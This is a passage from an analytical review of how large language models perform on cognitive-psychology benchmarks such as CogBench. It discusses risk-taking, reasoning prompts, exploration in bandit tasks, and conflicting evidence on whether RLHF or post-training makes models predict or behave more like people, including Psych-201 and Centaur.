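The hidden instructions also remain untested. A direct test would have one open-source model play the balloon game with and without an instruction to be careful. The regression shows that the proprietary models in the sample pumped more, but it doesn't show that anything about proprietary release caused this.

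The Qwen3 models are all downloadable, so comparing them can't show whether open release matters, but it gives some evidence about size. With thinking on, risk-taking fell from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest. With thinking off, only the smallest took many risks. If large models generally took more risks, the opposite should have happened, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap in 2024.

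A model's willingness to take risks may also depend on whether it stands to win or lose. Bini and colleagues tested this with a well-known pair of questions. In the first, you have been given 1,000 dollars and can either take another 500 for certain or take a 50 percent chance of another 1,000. In the second, you have been given 2,000 dollars and can either lose 500 for certain or take a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same choice, between a certain 1,500 dollars and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people nevertheless choose the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

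Larger models tended to answer such preference questions more like humans, so they may be both more cautious about gains and bolder about losses. CogBench measures risk-taking with a single number, which can't show both changes.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Coda-Forno and colleagues lifted the one-token limit to try two prompts that let a model write up to 300 tokens before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one. Take-a-step-back prompting asks it to state the key concepts and principles behind the question, then use them to find an answer.

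CogBench tested five models (GPT-4, text-bison, Claude-1, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2) on only two metrics, because longer answers took extra work to process. Some models ignored the word limit, and some became chaotic and didn't recover. The researchers averaged the five models' results, giving more weight to the more precise results.

| Change from the ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought | Take-a-step-back |
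|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the urn problem | +9.01% | +3.10% |
| Model-basedness | +64.59% | +118.59% |

The percentage gains in the model-basedness and accuracy rows aren't comparable, even though those in model-basedness look much larger. Accuracy on the urn problem can't exceed 1. A model that starts at 0.85 and improves by 9 percent reaches about 0.93, which cuts its average error by about half. Model-basedness has no such ceiling and can start near zero, where a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is an increase of 100 percent.

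Turning on thinking raised model-basedness by 4.5 points in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 3.7 points in the largest. These gains are fairly similar, but as percentages they are 540% and 122% because the smallest model started much lower.

Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred that chain-of-thought prompting works better for probability and take-a-step-back prompting for planning. This is plausible because Bayes' rule is a short series of calculations, while the two-step task requires understanding how the spaceships work. But they called the analysis an initial observation, and five models are too few to show that the difference between the two prompts would appear in other models.

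The experiment also had no control for the extra text. Both prompts let a model write up to 300 tokens instead of one, so the gains might have come from more computation of any kind. Javadov and colleagues tested this with two controls on the Qwen3 models. One took a majority vote over many short answers, and the other repeatedly asked the model to reconsider its answer. On the two-step task, both controls lowered model-basedness, from 0.84 to −0.08 and 0.28 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.05 to 2.23 and 0.80 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

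Their own prompting method, NeuReasoner, did much better with the same number of calls to the model. At each step the model chooses two specialized prompts, such as one about the logical structure of the problem and one that checks a proposed answer, and combines the results. With thinking off, this raised model-basedness to 4.41 in the smallest model but only to 3.56 in the largest. So how a model uses the extra computation seems to matter, at least on this task.

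In MotiveBench, chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy for most models. The average drop was 6.88 percent for models with up to 34 billion parameters and 3.14 percent for those with 70 billion or more. So the gains on the urn problem and the two-step task may not carry over to questions about why people act as they do.

### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, without a special prompt. On the urn problem, this reasoning had an even clearer effect in Qwen3 than chain-of-thought prompting had in 2024. With thinking on, all three sizes scored 1.60, which suggests that they were calculating the exact answer. With thinking off, the smallest model gave almost no weight to either the wheel or the ball. With thinking on, all three stopped neglecting the ball and gave both slightly more weight than people do. People underweight both, so a model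 that follows Bayes' rule should give them more weight.

Thinking also helped with the restless bandit, which most of the best-known models had done poorly on in 2024. The two larger Qwen3 models' scores rose from below 0.4 to above the human average. The balloon game remained hard, and no model reached 0.3.

The effect on exploration is less straightforward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared people with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on two bandit tasks. In one, a player spends ten rounds choosing between two machines with fixed average payouts. In the other, the player chooses among four machines whose average payouts drift over 300 rounds.

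To measure exploration, the researchers assumed that a player judges each machine by this sum:

appeal = estimated payout + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if chosen last time, otherwise 0)

φ measures directed exploration, and ρ measures the habit of repeating a choice. Suppose machine A has an estimated payout of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and machine B has an estimated payout of 8 with an uncertainty of 4. Leaving habit aside, a player with φ = 0.5 prefers A, by 10.5 to 10. A player with φ = 1 prefers B, by 12 to 11, because there is more to learn from B. A separate parameter measures random exploration.

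On the two-machine task, models that answered directly made more random choices than people and showed little directed exploration. Asking them to think out loud made them more like people. OpenAI's o3-mini, which is trained to reason, showed more directed exploration than people when set to think hard. Thinking also increased directed exploration in Qwen3 models of every size on the horizon task.

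But more exploration isn't necessarily an improvement. With thinking on, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's directed exploration was about three times the human average, yet it earned less than a random player in the same task. The results for random exploration were too erratic to interpret. Thinking raised it from −0.91 to 7.66 in the smallest model and lowered it from 3.00 to −0.06 in the middle one.

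On the four-machine task, thinking had much less effect on how models explored. It usually made them avoid unfamiliar machines less, but they still explored far less purposefully than people. People also lost the least money through poor choices. However, Zhang and colleagues found that thinking improved the models' earnings, in some cases to about the human level.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. They found reasoning models the most promising at exploitation, but too slow or expensive for many practical uses at the time. Tools and summaries of past results helped non-reasoning models, but these models still did worse than a simple linear regression. LLMs were more useful for exploration when the options had meanings they could use, because they could suggest which of many options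 were worth trying. CogBench's bandit tasks name the machines only with letters, so they don't test this ability.

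## Does RLHF make models behave more like people?

CogBench concluded in 2024 that RLHF makes models behave more like people. In 2026 three of its four authors, Binz, Coda-Forno and Schulz, joined a much larger study that found post-training makes models less like people. The later study has the better evidence, but it tested how well models predict what people do, whereas CogBench tests how models behave when they take part in experiments.

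### The evidence from CogBench

Each model's scores on the ten behavioral metrics form a point in a ten-dimensional space, and so do the average person's. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a method called UMAP to draw these points on a flat map. The models with RLHF were clearly separate from the rest and, on average, about half as far from people.

In the original ten dimensions they were only 11.7 percent closer. The smaller figure deserves more weight, because UMAP keeps similar points together but stretches or shrinks other distances, so half the distance on the map doesn't mean half the difference in behavior. Coda-Forno and colleagues noted that UMAP is mainly for visualization, so they took the second measurement.

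That measurement is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the ten squared differences. Squaring gives one large difference a lot of influence. A model that matches people on nine metrics but is 3 away on the tenth is at a distance of 3. A model that is 0.9 away on all ten is at √(10 × 0.81) ≈ 2.85, so it counts as more human-like although it matches people on none of them. Coda-Forno and colleagues normalized the metrics first, which helps with differences of scale, but one extreme score can still make a model look very unlike people.

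The 11.7 percent is also an unadjusted difference between two group averages, and the groups differ in more than RLHF. In the preprint's list of models, the median size is 70 billion parameters for models with RLHF and 13 billion for those without it. The RLHF group also contains all but one of the proprietary models. Some of the difference could come from size, or from something else that proprietary models have in common.

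For meta-cognition, CogBench did adjust for other features, using the same kind of regression as for size and risk. RLHF had a clear positive effect (β = 0.461, z = 5.9). Even the better well-known models scored below people on this metric, so an increase generally brings a model closer to human behavior.

If repeated runs inflated z for this result by the full factor of 3.2, as they may have done for risk-taking, the corrected value would be about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance.

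RLHF may also have taught the models to report confidence better without improving their judgment of their own choices. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well LLMs predict how groups of people answer questions, found that instruction-tuned models did much better when they wrote out percentages than when researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. In CogBench, models write their confidence as a number, which may favor models with this training.

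### What counted as RLHF

Coda-Forno and colleagues counted 11 models as having RLHF. Two are Claude models, which learned from AI feedback. The other nine are GPT-4, text-davinci-003, text-bison, the three LLaMA-2 chat models, a long-text version of the largest chat model, and two Vicuna models. The preprint doesn't explain why it counts the Vicuna models as having RLHF.

The accuracy of the Vicuna label matters more than two models out of 35 might suggest. A multilevel regression gets its cleanest evidence from models that share a base, and only six of the RLHF models share a base with a model that lacks RLHF. Two of those six are the Vicuna models, so if their RLHF label is wrong, a third of the models that provide the best evidence are in the wrong group.

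All six RLHF models were also trained on conversations. Only MPT-30b-chat and the three LongAlpaca models had conversational training without RLHF, so the regression has to rely on these four to separate the two effects. The LongAlpaca models also differ from all six RLHF models in how much text they can take in.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by LLMs, had the same difficulty isolating the effect of RLHF in Meta's models. Meta's post-training combines RLHF with instruction-tuning, safety filtering and work on answer format, and Meta doesn't release the intermediate versions. The study therefore attributes its results to post-training as a whole. CogBench's comparison of LLaMA-2 with its chat versions can't support a narrower claim either.

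### The 2026 study

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Researchers contributed the data after a public call. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people judge whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

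The models don't do the experiments. A model reads a transcript up to the point where the person responded, and the researchers record the probability it gives to what the person actually did. Its loss on that response is

loss = −ln(probability of the person's response)

A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. A lower average loss over all responses means the model predicts people better.

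Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Post-training made predictions worse on average, by 0.11 for instruction-tuning, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images.

These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and if losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model exceeded one from the base model about 53 percent of the time. The finding is convincing because it is consistent. The base model had the lower loss in almost every direct comparison, and the effect appeared in every area of psychology covered, with the largest losses in language and reasoning.

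The gap also grew over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over these generations, so worse pretraining doesn't explain the growing gap.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training increased models' loss and also reduced their accuracy in predicting people's choices. Overconfidence alone could explain the higher loss, but not the lower accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose machine A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 1.23, because it gives a probability of only 0.05 to the choice the other 40 people made. Both models still predict 60 percent of the choices correctly, because both give A the higher probability. Post-training must therefore also change which response a model gives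 the highest probability.

The main tests used plain text, without the formatting that chat models usually receive. Adding this formatting made the instruction-tuned models even worse at predicting people's behavior, so the plain-text prompts did not put post-trained models at a disadvantage.

### Why the two studies can disagree

The 2026 paper doesn't cite CogBench or discuss the conflict, so any explanation has to come from comparing the methods.

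CogBench's use of temperature zero may explain a good deal of this. In the example above, one model gives machine A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.95. The first does clearly better in Psych-201, but at temperature zero both would choose A every time and get the same CogBench score. A base model may reproduce the variety in human choices very well and get no credit for it in CogBench, because temperature zero removes that variety.

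Averages also hide differences among people. If half of all players pump a balloon twice and the other half ten times, a model that always pumps six times matches the human average but predicts no individual player's behavior. CogBench would score this model as perfectly human-like on risk, while Psych-201 would penalize it for every player.

The prompts also differ in whose history they contain. In Psych-201 a model always continues a record of what a real person did, while in CogBench it continues a record of its own choices, so an odd early choice can lead to more odd ones. Post-training might well help a model follow the instructions and play sensibly in CogBench's setup, even while making it worse at predicting people, but neither study tested this.

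The models also come from different periods. CogBench tested models mostly from 2023, and the gap in Qwen2 was still close to zero. Post-training may have done little harm in earlier models, though this wouldn't explain why it appeared to help. The choice of tasks probably matters less, because Psych-201 includes an earlier dataset with the horizon task, the two-step task and the balloon game.

The 2026 study has a much stronger design. It compares each base model with its post-trained counterpart, so size and pretraining data stay the same, whereas CogBench's 11.7 percent figure compares GPT-4 and Claude with a group consisting mostly of small LLaMA-2 variants. But the 2026 study doesn't show what RLHF does by itself either, because its post-training combines several methods.

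### Where post-training helps

One study tried to separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction-tuning. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version. The tasks covered subject-verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version gave significantly more human-like answers, including more human-like mistakes, and it was less certain where people disagreed more.

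This result directly supports CogBench's conclusion, and it concerns language, where Binz and colleagues found some of the largest losses. But it comes from a short conference abstract that covers one early model family and gives no effect sizes.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses far more data, and its results partly support both sides. It compares 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how well their probabilities correlate with people's decisions. The main test used 10,050 decisions from multi-round games in which people, for example, bargained over money, negotiated a price, or decided whether to trust a seller. The base model's probabilities correlated better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But post-trained models did better in the opening round, and in games and lotteries with only one decision.

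| Decisions to predict | Pairs where the base model was better | Pairs where the post-trained model was better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Two-player matrix games, played once | 14 | 57 |
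| Two-player matrix games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes models towards normative behavior, meaning what people approve of or what theory recommends. In games played once, people often do roughly what theory recommends. Their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Post-trained models were closer to this equilibrium than base models were. In games with many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and base models predicted their behavior better than post-trained models did.

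A simpler possible explanation is that base models are better at picking up one person's pattern. They are trained entirely to continue documents, and from the second round on, the prompt contains the person's own earlier decisions. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether base models' advantage comes from using this history or from something else about repeated play. If it comes from the history, Psych-201 would favor base models for the same reason, since its transcripts contain a person's whole session.

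The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training hurt predictions of risky choices as well. This may be because the measures differ. Suppose 60 percent of people take one gamble and 40 percent take another. A model that predicts 95 and 5 percent ranks the gambles correctly but exaggerates the preference. Correlation doesn't penalize that exaggeration, but the loss used by Binz and colleagues does.

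Hu and colleagues found a similar split in SimBench, which combines 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. The model must predict what share of a group gives each answer. A score of 0 is no better than predicting equal shares, and 100 is a perfect match. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction-tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942), and on the most divisive questions instruction-tuning lowered the score. On a question with two answers, it stops helping and starts hurting when the share of people who choose the more popular answer falls below roughly 75%.

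Hu and colleagues estimated that instruction-tuning raised the score by 6.46 points, probably because models followed the instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points because their predictions were less varied. But they read probabilities directly from base models and asked instruction-tuned models to write percentages, so part of the gain may come from this difference in method. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found that this kind of training also makes models' concepts less diverse.

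Post-training seems to help models predict people most when a question stands alone and people mostly agree, and to hurt most when people differ or react to what has happened before. Five of CogBench's seven tasks involve learning from a series of outcomes, so this evidence suggests that base models would predict people better on those five. It doesn't show which models would act more like people when they do the tasks themselves.

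### Centaur: training on human choices

Ordinary post-training rewards good answers, which aren't always the answers people give. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, on human choices. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, and the predecessor of Psych-201.

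The method left the original parameters unchanged and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. It trained them to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions around them. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

On people whose data Centaur had not seen, the average loss fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56 to 64 percent. Psychological models built for particular kinds of task averaged a loss of 0.56. Centaur also did better than the original Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of its training, with a loss of 1.65 compared with 1.92.

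The 2026 study tested Centaur again on new tasks and found an average improvement of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction-tuning. So post-training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, and the effect depends on what the training rewards.

Centaur's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of question. In SimBench it scored 8.54, higher than the Llama base model but lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 16.56. Centaur was better at preserving the variety in people's answers, while instruction-tuning helped most where people agreed.

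Centaur can also act as a participant, which is closer to what CogBench tests. When it made its own choices in the horizon task, it earned about as much as people (an average of 54.12 points per choice, compared with 52.78) and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players were model-free, some were model-based and some were a mixture, as in the human data, and a single average for model-basedness would hide this variation.

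The 2025 paper includes CogBench among its tests and reports that Centaur moved closer to people. It shows this on another two-dimensional map of the ten metrics, made with multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve the distances between points. This method should distort those distances less than UMAP does, but reducing ten dimensions to two can still distort them.

CogBench is not an independent test of Centaur, though, because Centaur was trained on data from people doing most of the benchmark's tasks. According to the paper's supplement, the training data, Psych-101, contains versions of the horizon task, the two-step task and the balloon game, along with experiments on probabilistic reasoning, instrumental learning and choices between sooner and later rewards. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires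 examining its training data carefully. The improvement on logical reasoning is better evidence that Centaur learned something general about people, because Psych-101 had no logical reasoning experiments.
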